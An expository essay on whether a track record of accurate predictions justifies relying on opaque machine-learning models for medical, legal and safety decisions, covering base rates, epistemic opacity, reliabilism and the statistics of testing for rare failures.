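# Whether predictive accuracy alone justifies relying on opaque models for legal and safety decisions

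## Accuracy, opacity, explanation and reliance

Hospitals, courts and engineering firms use statistical models to predict whether a patient will die within the year, whether a person released from jail will be arrested again, or whether a cable will fail. Developers make many of these models by machine learning, in which a program adjusts a large set of numbers until its outputs match the recorded outcomes of past cases. Some of these models predict better than experienced professionals, and for many of them, not even the developers can explain why a given input leads to a given output. Philosophers, lawyers and computer scientists disagree about whether a record of accurate predictions is enough to justify acting on such a model when someone's safety or legal rights are at stake.

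Suppose a hospital's model has been right about chest pain far more often than its cardiologists. It classifies a patient as safe to send home, but the cardiologist on duty would have kept her in, and nobody can find out what in her record produced the answer. A judge has the same problem when a risk score marks a defendant as safe to release, and so does an engineer when a monitoring system rates a plant as safe to run. *Justifiability and AI* (Babic, Cohen and Savulescu, 2026) discusses a real model of this sort, which researchers at Stanford fitted to electronic health records to predict which patients would die in the next 3 to 12 months. It is a deep neural network, a model made of many layers of simple calculations. Such predictions can also be badly wrong. *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions* (Rudin, 2018) mentions pollution models that rated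 highly polluted air as safe to breathe.

### What "accurate" measures

Predictive accuracy is the share of a model's predictions that are correct on cases outside its training data. (A model can score well on its training data by memorising it.) Accuracy counts missed problems and false alarms together, so statisticians also measure them separately. Sensitivity is the share of real problems that the model flags, and specificity is the share of harmless cases that it clears. The probability that a flagged case is a real problem also depends on the base rate, which is how common the problem is in the population where people use the model.

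Suppose 1 component in 1,000 has a dangerous fault, and a test has 99% sensitivity and 99% specificity. An inspector runs it on 100,000 components.

| | Faulty | Sound | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flagged | 99 | 999 | 1,098 |
| Cleared | 1 | 98,901 | 98,902 |
| Total | 100 | 99,900 | 100,000 |

Of the 1,098 flagged components, 99 are faulty, which is about 9%. Most people expect something near 99%. The figure is so low because sound components vastly outnumber faulty ones, so the 1% of sound components flagged by mistake far exceed the faulty ones flagged correctly. By Bayes's theorem, the chance that a flagged component is faulty is 0.99 × 0.001 divided by (0.99 × 0.001 + 0.01 × 0.999), or roughly 0.09.

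The test's overall accuracy here is 99%. Clearing every component without inspecting it would be right 99.9% of the time but would find no faults. So a claim that a model is "right far more often than the experts" can mean very little when the outcome is rare, and anyone who hears it should ask for sensitivity and specificity separately.

In the same table, a "safe" verdict is much more reliable. Only 1 of the 98,902 cleared components is faulty, compared with 1 in 1,000 before the test. But this figure also depends on the base rate. If 1 component in 10 were faulty, about 92% of the same test's flags would be correct, but roughly 1 in 900 cleared components would be faulty.

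Many models output a probability instead of a verdict. These probabilities should be calibrated, meaning that they match observed frequencies, so that about 75% of the events given a 75% chance happen. A calibrated model can still be useless. In the first example, where 0.1% of components have a fault, a model that assigned every component a 0.1% chance of a fault would be perfectly calibrated but would give the inspector no idea where to look. A model can also rank cases sensibly but be badly calibrated, for example by assigning a 99% chance of a fault to a group in which 9% have one. A judge who releases defendants below some level of risk could do real harm with such a model, because her rule uses the probability and not the ranking.

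### Secret models and complicated ones

Rudin, a computer scientist who builds models for medicine and criminal justice, uses "black box" for a function that is either too complicated for any human to comprehend or proprietary. These two kinds of opacity call for different remedies. Her main example of a proprietary model is COMPAS, a commercial tool that American courts use in bail and parole decisions to estimate the risk that someone will be arrested again. It uses more than 130 factors, and its owner does not publish the formula. Yet Doboszewski and Elder (2026), in *Black Boxes in Black Hole Imaging*, note that nothing in the tool's documentation suggests it is too complex to follow. If it isn't, publishing the formula would solve the problem. The formula may not even be worth keeping secret, since according to Rudin a model of three rules, using only age and the number of past crimes,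 predicts re-arrest equally well.

Disclosure helps far less with a deep neural network. Buijsman (2026) points out in *Accuracy is not all you need! The Reasons to Require AI Explainability* that people already have access to every operation such a network performs. But there are too many operations to survey, and no single one corresponds to anything a person would recognise as a consideration. One result is that people discover errors when they occur in use. Tesla's driving software, for example, mistook the full moon for an orange traffic light and slowed cars down in the middle of the highway, an error that few people would have thought to test for.

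Philosophers usually call this "epistemic opacity", a term from Paul Humphreys's work on computer simulation. Humphreys (2009), in *The philosophical novelty of computer simulation methods*, calls a process epistemically opaque to a person at a given time if that person does not then know all of its epistemically relevant elements. It is *essentially* opaque to someone whose nature makes it impossible to know them all. Opacity in this sense depends on the person and the time. COMPAS is opaque to a defendant today and might be less so next year, after a lawsuit, but it was never opaque in this way to the staff who wrote it. A simulation that runs through more steps than any person or group could check is essentially opaque to all human beings, and so is a large neural network.

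The definition's weakness is the phrase "epistemically relevant elements". Beisbart (2021), in *Opacity thought through*, argues that it faces a problem however the computation is divided. If the steps are few and large, a scientist can know them all, so the simulation is not opaque. Nobody can know every step if each is a single addition, but it is doubtful that each addition is relevant. Beisbart proposes instead that a method is opaque to the degree that it is difficult for humans to know and understand why its outcomes arise. This definition suits the hospital case better. A team of clerks could in principle verify every multiplication behind the "safe to send home" verdict and show that the computer calculated correctly, but still not know why this patient counted as safe.

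### Three things people mean by "explanation"

An engineer who has to anticipate a model's failures wants an explanation of how it works in general, including which inputs matter, in which direction, and where it tends to go wrong. A patient wants to know why the model gave a particular output in her case rather than another. Buijsman observes that both kinds of explanation are missing for deep networks.

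Explaining how a model works may not help at all to justify a decision based on it. Babic and colleagues imagine a simple, fully transparent procedure for ranking patients who need an organ. It weighs all the accepted medical factors properly, but lowers a patient's chances by a tenth if they drive a red sports car. Nobody should accept this procedure, even though everyone can see exactly how it works. In their mortality example, a full account of how the model arrived at a patient's likely date of death would also leave open whether the doctor ought to tell him.

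Philosophers of action describe this gap by distinguishing normative reasons, which count in favour of an action, from motivating reasons, for which somebody actually acts. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Reasons for Action* (2016) gives the example of a Chancellor who introduces a tax on sugary drinks. One normative reason for the tax is that it will reduce child obesity. If she is corrupt and introduces it to help her husband's low-sugar drinks company, his profits are her motivating reason, but they don't count in favour of the tax.

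Babic and colleagues apply the distinction to opaque models by analogy with appeals courts. An American appeals judge reviewing a trial decision asks whether the stated reasons are sound and whether the trial judge made legal errors, but does not try to find out what actually went on in the trial judge's head. They argue that people affected by an algorithm should likewise ask for normative reasons, which humans can supply by moral argument even when the model is a black box. Those affected should stop expecting motivating reasons from a post hoc explanation, an account of the output that a separate method produces afterwards. Muralidharan and Savulescu (2026), in *All you need is…. justification*, also rank justification above transparency, but they look to the algorithm itself to give people an understanding of why its decision is correct, whereas Babic and colleagues doubt that anyone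 can automate the moral reasoning.

*Explainable AI Does not Provide Reason Explanations* argues that motivating reasons involve normative attitudes, and that it is unclear how the internal states of a black-box model could amount to those. It is therefore a stretch to speak of a model's motivating reasons, and the phrase can only be a loose way of referring to whatever caused the output.

The causes of a decision still matter, though, even in the courtroom comparison. Babic and colleagues admit in a footnote that an appeals court would care about evidence of a bribe, but they treat this as an extreme exception. A bribe matters partly because it helps predict that the judge will rule for whoever pays next time, and knowing what drives a model's outputs would be useful in the same way. Someone who only wants to evaluate a past decision can perhaps do without that knowledge, but anyone who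 plans to keep using the model gives up a good source of evidence by ignoring it.

### Reliance is less than trust

Relying on an output means acting on it as if it were true, without checking it independently. Trusting a person usually involves more. In *On the Justified Use of AI Decision Support in Evidence-Based Medicine*, Holm (2023) uses a standard philosophical distinction between trust as mere reliability and genuine trust, which depends on the other party's motives. An opaque model has no motives of the right kind, so it can be reliable but not genuinely trusted. Holm concludes that the debate about "trust in AI" is mostly about whether a clinician is justified in using the output of a reliable but opaque system, which is a narrower and clearer question.

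Ross (2022), in *AI and the expert*, points out that laypeople defer to doctors and structural engineers, and live near nuclear power plants, based on reasoning they could not follow. She takes this relation as a blueprint for the ethical use of opaque AI. The comparison is fair for the patient, who is no worse informed about the network than about the cardiologist. It fits the cardiologist less well, because her colleagues can follow her reasoning and tell her that she has overlooked something, whereas no trained group can follow the reasoning of a complex network.

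People can also rely too little or too much on a model, however accurate it is. Buijsman reports an experiment by Schemmer and colleagues in which participants judged whether hotel reviews were deceptive and then saw the output of a system with 86% accuracy. When they disagreed with the system, they kept their own answer 72% of the time, and they ended up right in 53.9% of cases, slightly below the 55.5% of a group without the system. Dell'Acqua's study of 181 professional recruiters found too much reliance instead. Those with an 85% accurate assistant chose worse than those with a 75% accurate one, apparently because they stopped making an effort. Neither experiment involved life-and-death decisions, but both show that a model's accuracy can differ from the accuracy of the decisions people make with it, which is what affects patients and defendants.

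### The argument in four steps

The case for acting on an accurate but opaque model can be set out like this:

1. The model was accurate on past cases.
2. The next case is relevantly like them.
3. A correct answer is all the decision needs.
4. So we may rely on the model.

Premise 1 is documented, provided that "accurate" refers to the errors that matter and assumes a realistic base rate. The dispute is over premises 2 and 3.

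The difficulty in premise 2 is the word "relevantly". No two patients are alike in every respect, so the premise has to mean that the new patient resembles the old ones in whatever respects the model's success depended on. With an interpretable model, one built so that a person can read how each input affects the output, a doctor can look up what those respects are. With an opaque model, she has to establish the resemblance some other way. She may still be able to do so. Doboszewski and Elder argue that opaque methods can be reliable parts of an astronomical inference, but they would trust them only where other methods provide independent checks on the results. The hospital at night often can't wait for a second analysis, as astronomers can.

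If premises 1 and 2 are true, there is good reason to *believe* the model's answer, at least for reliabilists, who hold that a belief is justified when the process behind it usually yields true beliefs. Premise 3 is needed to get from believing the answer to acting on it. Buijsman distinguishes the two as epistemic and normative justification, and argues that the first does not imply the second.

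The dispute over premise 3 is most developed in medicine. Holm distinguishes two positions. The Validation View allows a clinician to use a black-box output once the system has passed the safety and reliability tests that drugs and devices must pass. The Explanation View also requires an account of why the system produced that output. Holm discusses a case from Bjerring and Busch in which an opaque system ranks removing both breasts as the best treatment for a woman with breast cancer. Even if the ranking is correct, her doctor cannot tell her why this option should do better than less drastic ones, so they cannot deliberate about it together, as the ideal of shared decision-making requires. Holm allows that validated accuracy may be enough for some decisions to which this ideal does not apply.

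Babic and colleagues would let the doctor use a model without an explanation, but they too reject premise 3 as it stands, because they ask that the model be justifiable as well as reliable. This extra condition is stricter in some cases than in others. Premise 3 is close to true when an engineer decides whether to shut down a pump, because the decision isn't about a person who could be owed reasons. But a defendant whom a court keeps in jail has a claim to reasons, and the court may owe them to him even if the prediction was right.

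## The argument that a good track record is enough

A hospital or court needs grounds for believing a prediction before it asks whether it owes anyone an explanation. The strongest case for doing without explanations is that a good track record can provide those grounds. Its defenders appeal to a general theory of justified belief, to drugs that doctors prescribed for decades without knowing how they worked, and to human experts, whose reasoning is also opaque.

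### Justified belief without reasons

Many philosophers hold that a person is justified in believing something only if she has good reasons for it and could state them on reflection. In 1979 the philosopher Alvin Goldman proposed an alternative, process reliabilism, which holds that a belief is justified if the process that produced it tends to produce true beliefs. Eyesight in good light is such a process, unlike wishful thinking. A small child who sees a dog is therefore justified in believing that a dog is in front of her, although she knows nothing about retinas and has never wondered whether her eyes are reliable.

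One lucky success doesn't make a process reliable. Durán and Formanek (2018), in *Grounds for trust*, borrow Goldman's example of an espresso machine to illustrate this. If a reliable machine made today's good cup and its owner keeps the machine, tomorrow's cup will probably be good too, but she has no such assurance if a bad machine made today's cup by luck.

Durán and Formanek use the theory to answer a sceptical argument about computer simulations. The argument is that scientists are justified in believing a result only if they can check every step that led to it, so nobody is justified in believing the results of a large simulation. Durán and Formanek reject this requirement. On their view, computational reliabilism, a researcher is justified in believing a simulation's result if the simulation is reliable, meaning that it yields trustworthy results most of the time. In *Epistemology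 Gives a Future to Complementarity in Human-AI Interactions*, Ferrario, Facchini and Durán (2026) give a version that also covers AI systems, in which a person is justified in accepting a system's output as adequate for a task if and only if the system is reliable for that task.

A good track record is evidence of a model's reliability only for the same task. A good record on chest pain is no reason to trust a model on headaches, and even on chest pain the model may be less reliable at another hospital. *Beyond transparency* (Durán, 2025) mentions IBM's Watson for Oncology, a program that recommended cancer treatments. It succeeded in the American market, but in South Korea and Denmark only a fraction of its recommendations came close to what local doctors thought best.

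The justification is also defeasible, meaning that further information can cancel it. If a nurse discovers that someone entered another patient's blood test into the model, the doctor loses her reason to believe its output, "safe to send home", even though the model is as reliable as before.

Durán distinguishes a track record from reliability, which he takes to be a propensity to get things right across the relevant cases. The record is evidence of that propensity. His example of a record that justifies nothing is a neural network that the computer scientists Xiaolin Wu and Xi Zhang built in 2016 to tell criminals from non-criminals by their faces. They used more than 1,850 identity photographs, of which about 1,120 showed people without convictions. The network scored 0.954 on a standard measure, which Durán reads as being right about 95% of the time. Strictly, the measure is the probability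 that the network ranks a random criminal above a random non-criminal. Wu and Zhang also retrained the network with randomly assigned labels to see whether it could score well by memorising photographs, and its accuracy fell to 48%, about chance level.

According to Durán, nobody is justified in believing that a man is a criminal because a network classifies him as one. Criminality depends on laws and social conditions, and the network is not connected to anything researchers know about them.

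A plain reliabilist could give a simpler answer. If the network fails on a larger and more varied set of photographs, as Durán suspects it might, then it was never reliable, and Goldman's theory already correctly implies that beliefs based on it are unjustified. If it stayed accurate on strangers at a realistic base rate, it is hard to see why the belief that a particular stranger has a conviction would be unjustified, even if acting on it would be repugnant. But even perfect accuracy wouldn't support the "law of normality" for innocent faces that Wu and Zhang announced, because a pattern in photographs doesn't explain crime.

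### Reasons for thinking a process reliable

Goldman's theory is hard to use as advice because it requires only that the process be reliable, not that the believer have any reason to think it is. A hospital choosing between two models has to go by the evidence it has. Durán and Formanek therefore require a researcher to give reasons if she claims that a simulation is reliable, though she may believe a reliable simulation's output without justifying each step of the computation. Her reasons could include tests against measurements or a history of successful use. Schmidt and Blatt (2026), in *Responsible Assessment of Beliefs Based on Computational Results*, call the combined view a hybrid. The reliability of the process justifies the belief "externally", whether or not anyone knows about it, and the reasons people have justify their reliance "internally".

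Those reasons need support as well. Durán and Formanek imagine a simulation of housing segregation that takes its starting positions from a random-number generator. If the generator's numbers aren't random, nobody can trust the results, so trusting the simulation requires trusting the generator, and then the test that approved it. They admit they can't say where this chain ends. In practice it can end at an observation that doesn't depend on the model. For example, a hospital can telephone a patient a month after the model cleared her and ask whether she has had a heart attack.

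Anyone who calls a process "reliable" must also say how often it has to be right. A process that is right slightly more often than wrong produces true beliefs "most of the time", but no emergency department should use it. Schmidt and Blatt argue that the required rate depends on the moral stakes. As a rough illustration, suppose that sending home a patient who is about to have a heart attack is 500 times as bad as keeping a healthy patient overnight unnecessarily. If *p* is the patient's chance of a heart attack, the hospital should send her home only when 500*p* is less than 1 − *p*, which means *p* is below 1 in 501. A "safe" verdict therefore has to be right about 99.8% of the time. If the hospital only wanted to know which patients need a reminder letter, 80% might be enough.

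Durán, in *Hacia una epistemología de algoritmos*, reports Humphreys's objection that some errors are so egregious that they should destroy confidence in an algorithm however rarely they occur. Tesla's orange moon seems to be an error of this kind. It was a tiny share of what the software detected, but hearing about it makes people wonder what else the software might do. Durán replies by adding conditions to computational reliabilism that are supposed to prevent such errors. This may save the theory, but it means giving up the claim that frequent correct outputs are enough.

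Nobody in this debate needs to claim that reliability settles what to do. When Durán and Karin Jongsma applied the theory to medicine in 2021, they held that reliability is necessary but not sufficient to justify a physician's action.

### Treatments that worked before anyone knew why

In 2019 the philosopher Alex John London made a case from medicine that doesn't depend on any theory of knowledge. He argued that medicine has rarely met the standard that critics of opaque models often assume, which is that an expert should be able to explain her recommendations by citing causes, as a structural engineer can explain why a bridge will hold. Doctors prescribed aspirin for pain for nearly a century without understanding its mechanism. They have used lithium to stabilise mood for half a century, and why it works is still uncertain. In both cases they acted on evidence that patients got better.

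Plausible explanations have badly misled doctors. Surgeons long preferred radical mastectomy to smaller operations because they believed that removing as much tissue as possible would make breast cancer less likely to return. Clinical trials showed that this was false. A mistaken theory about how drugs act led doctors to give women with end-stage breast cancer very high doses of chemotherapy followed by transplants of their own bone marrow. In one trial, researchers gave high doses of beta-carotene and retinol to people at high risk of lung cancer, but had to stop early because those who took the supplements developed lung cancer and died more often than those who didn't.

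London also points out that about nine in ten drugs that enter development never win approval, and that half of those that reach the last phase of trials fail there. This happens even though developers now try to choose drugs by reasoning about mechanisms. He concludes that when causal knowledge is this incomplete, careful testing is a better guide than explanation. A hospital that chooses a simpler but less sensitive model will leave more cancers undiagnosed.

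This is a strong argument against requiring an explanation in every case, but a weaker one for relying on predictive accuracy, because drug trials and accuracy tests measure different things. A trial compares patients who get the drug with similar patients who don't, so it shows the effect of giving the drug. A test on old records shows only that a model's outputs match what happened to patients under the care they received.

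Rich Caruana and colleagues found that an accurate neural network for predicting death from pneumonia predicted a lower risk for patients with asthma than for other patients. Hospitals usually sent asthmatics straight to intensive care, and the extra care kept more of them alive. A doctor who sent them home because of the low score would have put them in great danger.

Caruana's team preferred a less accurate model that they could read and correct. London, by contrast, argues that the network's output was right as a prediction of who dies *under standard care*, and that it could help find patients who need more care than they usually get. Nobody had tested it as a guide to who can do without care. He would restrict each system to the decisions for which it has been validated. Before doctors use it, he would have researchers compare it with standard care in trials that measure outcomes that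 matter to patients.

With that condition added, the comparison with aspirin is fair, but it supports relying only on models that have passed such trials, not on those that have merely been accurate on past cases.

Even after a trial, an opaque model may differ from a drug in how it fails. Doctors don't know why lithium works, but they know a good deal about how it goes wrong, which they learned from experience, as London would expect. They measure its level in the blood because a little too much is poisonous. Lithium is the same substance in every patient and fails in a few familiar ways, whereas a neural network computes something different for each patient, and its failures may have little in common.

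London's argument about medicine applies where knowledge of causes is missing, and he accepts that structural engineers understand the causes they work with. His argument therefore doesn't support replacing a sound calculation of the load on a bridge with an opaque prediction.

### Human experts are opaque too

London adds that doctors' judgement is itself opaque. Patients in the clinic often differ from those in trials, so doctors constantly adjust for age or other illnesses. They do this using associations they may be unable to describe, and equally qualified colleagues might decide differently.

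John Zerilli and co-authors turned this observation into a general argument in 2019. They reviewed evidence that people often have poor access to the causes of their own decisions, and argued that critics hold algorithms to a standard that humans don't meet. When a judge explains a ruling, she cites considerations and aims, and nobody asks for a description of her neurons. Zerilli and his co-authors think that people should expect the same sort of explanation from an algorithm, and that demands to see its inner architecture go too far.

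Their argument opposes one kind of explanation and defends another, so it doesn't show that accuracy is enough. Ross observes that when the stakes are high, people require an explanation that makes sense to them before they accept another person's judgement as fair. If machines had to meet the same standard, a model that offered only a verdict and a success rate would fail it. Ross instead compares opaque systems with experts, which comes closer to defending accuracy alone. She argues that people want transparency mainly as a sign of trustworthiness, and that opaque systems may be acceptable if their trustworthiness can be established in some other way.

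Mario Günther and Atoosa Kasirzadeh replied to Zerilli in 2022 that there may well be a double standard, but the higher standard for machines is appropriate. There are good reasons to agree. A person's stated reasons are informative partly because listeners already know a lot about people. They know that a tired doctor may skip steps and a proud one may refuse to change her mind, and they can be confident that neither will mistake the moon for a traffic light. They don't have this background knowledge about neural networks.

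A doctor with a blind spot harms only her own patients, and a colleague with different blind spots may notice the problem. If a hundred hospitals use the same model, its blind spots affect patients at all of them, and running the model again is useless as a second opinion.

A colleague can also answer questions. Lim, Schaefer and Savulescu (2025), in *Critical Engagement*, imagine a doctor who favours one treatment and consults a transparent model, which recommends another, partly because of the patient's ethnicity. She investigates, learns of an associated genetic disposition she had overlooked, and changes her mind. In another case she might find that the model had made a rare mistake. With an opaque model, she could only accept its recommendation or keep to her own. Lim and colleagues accept that tests can establish a model's accuracy and fairness without anyone knowing how it works. They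 treat the chance to examine its reasoning as an additional benefit, which hospitals have to weigh against any loss of accuracy.

Defenders of opaque models can still fairly reply that machines are much easier to test than people. A hospital can run a model on 10,000 old cases and count the errors, but it can't do this with a cardiologist. Few patients have seen their doctor's error rate, and they rely on her training and licence instead. It is therefore reasonable to demand more testing from a model than from a doctor, since the demand is easy to meet. Whether to demand more explanation as well depends on how much accuracy would be lost and on whether the tests leave important questions unanswered.

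A similar dispute has arisen about science. Inkeri Koskinen argues that science depends on rationally grounded trust between researchers, and that opaque AI rules out such trust because the application isn't a suitable object of it. Peters (2024) replies in *Living with Uncertainty* that scientists don't need full transparency to trust research that uses AI.

### Norman and Mr. Truetemp

The best-known objections to reliabilism involve two imaginary people who resemble a doctor with an opaque model. Laurence BonJour described the first, Norman, in 1980. Norman is a perfectly reliable clairvoyant about certain subjects, but he has no evidence that clairvoyance is possible or that he has the power. One day he comes to believe, correctly, that the President is in New York, though he has no other evidence about where the President is. Norman's belief is justified on the simplest version of Goldman's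 theory, because a reliable process produced it. BonJour thinks this can't be right, because the belief is no better than a hunch from Norman's own point of view, and it is irrational of him to hold it.

Keith Lehrer's example from 1990 is even closer to the hospital case. A surgeon secretly implants a device in the head of a man called Truetemp. The device measures the temperature and gives him accurate thoughts about it. He correctly thinks that it is 104 degrees Fahrenheit, and never asks why he keeps having such thoughts. Lehrer concludes that Truetemp has correct information but doesn't *know* the temperature, because he has no idea that the information is correct.

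Goldman defended his theory by adding a condition. A reliable process justifies a belief only if the believer has no other reliable way of thinking available that would have led him to give the belief up. Norman did have one, because he could have reflected that people who seem to have such powers generally turn out not to have them. The condition explains why Norman's belief isn't justified, but it also makes justification depend partly on the believer's own perspective, as BonJour wanted.

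Now suppose that Truetemp buys a thermometer. Over a month he writes down 200 of his temperature thoughts and compares each with the reading, and they always agree to within a degree. He still knows nothing about the device that produces these thoughts, but unlike Norman, he now has an excellent reason to believe the next one. A known track record therefore removes the objection, even without an explanation. This seems to be the most important point in favour of relying on opaque models, and people who insist that an unexplained output can never justify a belief have no good answer to it.

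However, Truetemp's justification now rests on an argument from past cases to the next one, so it is only as good as that argument. If he took all his readings between 50 and 90 degrees, they give him little reason to trust a thought that the furnace room is at 300. He also needed the thermometer, because if he had checked each temperature thought only against the next one, the device would have passed however bad it was. Hospitals and courts can make this mistake without noticing. If a court detains everyone a model rates as dangerous, it never finds out which of them would have committed no crime, so the model's track record leaves out its errors about them.

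It also matters who has to know the record. A nurse on the night shift probably hasn't read the validation study, which tested the model on cases with known answers. On her own, she seems to be in the same position as Truetemp before he bought the thermometer. Schmidt and Blatt argue that most users and most of the people affected have to depend on certification by institutions that examine the evidence for them. If the hospital uses only certified models, the nurse has her own reason to rely on the model, and it is a decent reason as long as the certifier actually examined the evidence.

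The cardiologist's position is harder than Norman's in one respect, because she has evidence of her own and it contradicts the model. The model's general record of success doesn't settle what she should believe when she has examined the patient and disagrees. To settle that, she would need to know how often the model has been right in disagreements like this one.

### One output, many processes

Her difficulty is an example of what philosophers call the generality problem. Reliabilists judge a belief by the process that produced it, but the same process can be described in many ways. The chest-pain verdict came from a computer, from this particular model, and from this model applied to a patient with diabetes. Each description covers a different set of cases and may have a different error rate.

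To use invented figures, suppose the model is 95% accurate across 10,000 patients but only 70% accurate among the 1,000 of them who have diabetes, which can make the signs of a heart attack harder to recognise. Suppose also that the hospital recorded whether the cardiologist agreed with the model.

| Process | Patients | Correct | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| The model, on any patient | 10,000 | 9,500 | 95% |
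| The model, on a patient without diabetes | 9,000 | 8,800 | 97.8% |
| The model, on a patient with diabetes | 1,000 | 700 | 70% |
| The same, when the cardiologist agrees | 600 | 540 | 90% |
| The same, when the cardiologist disagrees | 400 | 160 | 40% |

Patients with diabetes are a tenth of the total but account for 300 of the 500 errors, and a hospital that looked only at the first row would miss this disparity.

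Suppose the model now classifies a woman with diabetes as safe to send home, and the cardiologist disagrees. A doctor who believes the model is using a process that can correctly be described as 95%, 70% or 40% reliable. If the only possible answers are "safe" and "not safe", the cardiologist is right whenever the model is wrong, which is in 60% of their disagreements. The hospital should therefore follow the cardiologist and keep this patient in, even though the model's general record of 95% supports sending her home.

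If we always chose the narrowest description, such as "this model, on this patient, tonight", it would apply to a single case and its accuracy would be either 100% or 0%. Every true belief would then count as justified, even a lucky guess. Very broad descriptions are no better, since "believing what a computer shows" groups the chest-pain model with a broken calculator. Goldman noticed the difficulty in 1979. Earl Conee and Richard Feldman argued in 1998 that reliabilists had found no principled way to choose a description, and philosophers still disagree about whether there is one.

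Statisticians face the same choice when they estimate the probability of a single event, and call it the reference class problem. The philosopher Hans Reichenbach recommended using the narrowest class for which there are reliable statistics. His advice is sensible for the hospital and explains why the 40% figure should override the 95% one, but following it requires enough data. If the validation study had covered 400 patients instead of 10,000, it would have included about 40 with diabetes, and the cardiologist would have disagreed with the model about only 16 of them. Sixteen cases are too few for a dependable error rate, so the hospital would have to choose between that imprecise figure and a more precise one for a broader group that matches the patient less closely.

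Computational reliabilists reduce the problem by tying reliability to a task. Ferrario and colleagues treat the process as the repeated use of the same system for the same task, following the same procedure. They also ask for error rates in subgroups, because good overall results can hide failures in some of them. This would have exposed the poor results in patients with diabetes. But the requirement doesn't specify which subgroups to examine, and there are far too many to examine them all, since twenty yes-or-no facts about a patient define more than a million combinations.

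Opacity makes this worse. A doctor using an interpretable model can see which facts affect the output and concentrate on those. If the model is opaque, she can still count errors in any group that someone has thought of and recorded, but the model doesn't show her which groups to check.

A description of the process should also include the person who reads the output. Schmidt and Blatt discuss a rescue robot whose screen might label an object "door, 100%". An inexperienced police officer may conclude that it is certainly a door, whereas someone who knows the system's limits will be more careful. The same output can therefore be part of a reliable process for one of them and an unreliable one for the other. The experiments with hotel reviews and recruiters fit a wider pattern. Ferrario and colleagues cite Vaccaro and co-authors, who analysed more than 100 studies and found that people with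 AI support often did better than people alone, but on average did not do better than whichever was stronger alone, the person or the system.

The narrowest group that includes a defendant and has good statistics might be defined by race, and a court may have to refuse to use it even if it would make the prediction more accurate.

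## How much a test record can show about rare failures

Suppose a hospital has chosen the right group of patients, tested its model on them, and knows that tonight's patient belongs to the same group. Premise 2 of the argument is then true, and the remaining question is how much the test results show. They give a precise estimate of how often common errors occur. If a model is wrong about 500 of 10,000 patients, its true error rate is almost certainly between 4.5% and 5.5%. But the errors that matter most in safety decisions are often rare, and a test may not contain any.

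### What a clean record rules out

Say a model has passed *n* tests without failing, and let *p* be its chance of failing on any one case. If the cases are independent, its chance of passing all of them is (1 − *p*)^*n*. A long clean record would be very improbable if *p* were high, so it counts as evidence against high values of *p*. Statisticians commonly exclude a value if it would produce such a record at most one time in twenty:

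(1 − *p*)^*n* ≤ 0.05

Taking logarithms gives *n* ≥ ln 0.05 / ln(1 − *p*). For small *p*, ln(1 − *p*) is nearly −*p*, and ln 0.05 is about −3, so the tester needs roughly 3/*p* clean trials. Conversely, *n* clean trials exclude failure rates above about 3/*n*.

| Failure rate to exclude | Clean trials needed |
|---|---|
| 1 in 100 | 299 |
| 1 in 1,000 | 2,995 |
| 1 in 10,000 | 29,956 |
| 1 in 1,000,000 | about 3 million |

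These numbers apply only if the test produces no failures. With one failure, the tester needs about 4,740 trials instead of 2,995 to rule out a failure rate of 1 in 1,000.

When statisticians say that the record excludes these rates "at 95% confidence", they mean that a model with a failure rate that high would fail the test at least 95% of the time. The phrase is easily misread as a 95% chance that the true rate is lower. If a developer tests twenty models with that failure rate, there is about a 64% chance that at least one passes, and a hospital that hears only about that one will be badly misled.

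The required number of trials is feasible for many medical decisions. The earlier chest-pain example required that fewer than 1 in 501 "safe" verdicts be wrong. To exclude a higher rate, the hospital would have to follow up about 1,500 patients the model had cleared and find that none had a heart attack.

To estimate how often a model fails in a particular way, a test should count only the cases where that failure was possible. Suppose a hospital tests a model on 10,000 patients, of whom 100 are having heart attacks, and the model flags all 100. The hospital has only 100 trials of whether the model misses heart attacks, so the model could still be missing 3% of heart attacks. Ruling out a miss rate of 1 in 1,000 would take nearly 3,000 heart attacks.

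### Software that must almost never fail

Aircraft need much lower failure rates than this. Regulators have asked that each critical system on an airliner fail catastrophically less than once in a billion hours of operation. Littlewood and Strigini (1993) point out in *Validation of Ultrahigh Dependability for Software-Based Systems* that even at this rate, a fleet of 1,000 aircraft would have about a 10% chance of at least one such failure in a given system over 30 years, and each aircraft has many critical systems.

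Also in 1993, NASA engineers Butler and Finelli calculated in *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software* how long it would take to test a system to this standard. They took a requirement of at most a one-in-a-billion chance of failure during a ten-hour flight. A system that just meets it fails once every ten billion hours on average. The expected wait for the first failure is about 1.14 million years with one copy running, or 114 years with 10,000 copies running side by side.

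Testing takes less time for systems that receive inputs slowly in use but can be tested quickly. A flight controller handles ten or more inputs a second. Butler and Finelli calculate that testing would take 1.3 years for a system that receives one input a day, if a computer could test each input in a tenth of a second. A hospital's model is more like this slower system, because a computer can run thousands of patient records through it in minutes. But Butler and Finelli warn that the tester must also find out whether each answer was correct. A hospital can therefore test its model only on patients whose outcomes were recorded.

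Extrapolation might also save time, since failures become rarer as developers repair the program after each one. In one program that Butler and Finelli discuss, the failure probability per input fell from 0.98 after the first repair to 0.0008 after the sixth. If that trend continued, the program would meet the aircraft requirement after 23 repairs, but finding the 23rd bug alone would require running it for 340,000 years.

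Littlewood and Strigini explain that progress slows so much because the bugs that cause frequent failures show up first, and the ones that remain are harder to find and matter less individually. In some large systems, about a third of the faults each caused an error only once in 5,000 years of running. A repair can also introduce a new fault, so the tester can't just add the failure-free hours from before the repair to those after it. The same applies when a developer retrains a neural network, because the earlier hours were recorded on a different version.

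Littlewood and Strigini also approach the problem as Bayesians, who start with a degree of belief about the failure rate and revise it as evidence comes in. They consider a tester who starts with no relevant knowledge and sees the program run for *t*₀ hours without failing. Her probability that it will run for another *t* hours is then

*t*₀ / (*t*₀ + *t*)

If a system runs for a given time without failing, that record alone justifies only even odds that it will run for the same time again without failing. Even odds on a billion hours would therefore require a billion hours of failure-free testing. An assessor who wants even odds on a million hours but can test for only a thousand must have been almost that confident before the test began.

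Engineers can make a bridge much stronger than its expected load requires and be fairly sure that it will stand under normal traffic, because load is a known source of stress and heavier loads cause more of it. Software usually has no equivalent safety margin, because it fails on particular combinations of inputs that nobody thought of, and these needn't be extreme.

A developer's past successes are limited evidence that its next program will be reliable. If a method has produced *n* sufficiently reliable programs in *n* attempts, and the assessor started with no opinion about the method, her probability that the next one will succeed is (*n* + 1)/(*n* + 2). After ten successes out of ten, the new program still has a 1 in 12 chance of not being reliable enough. Mathematical proof can show that a program matches its specification, but the specification may poorly describe the conditions the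 program will face.

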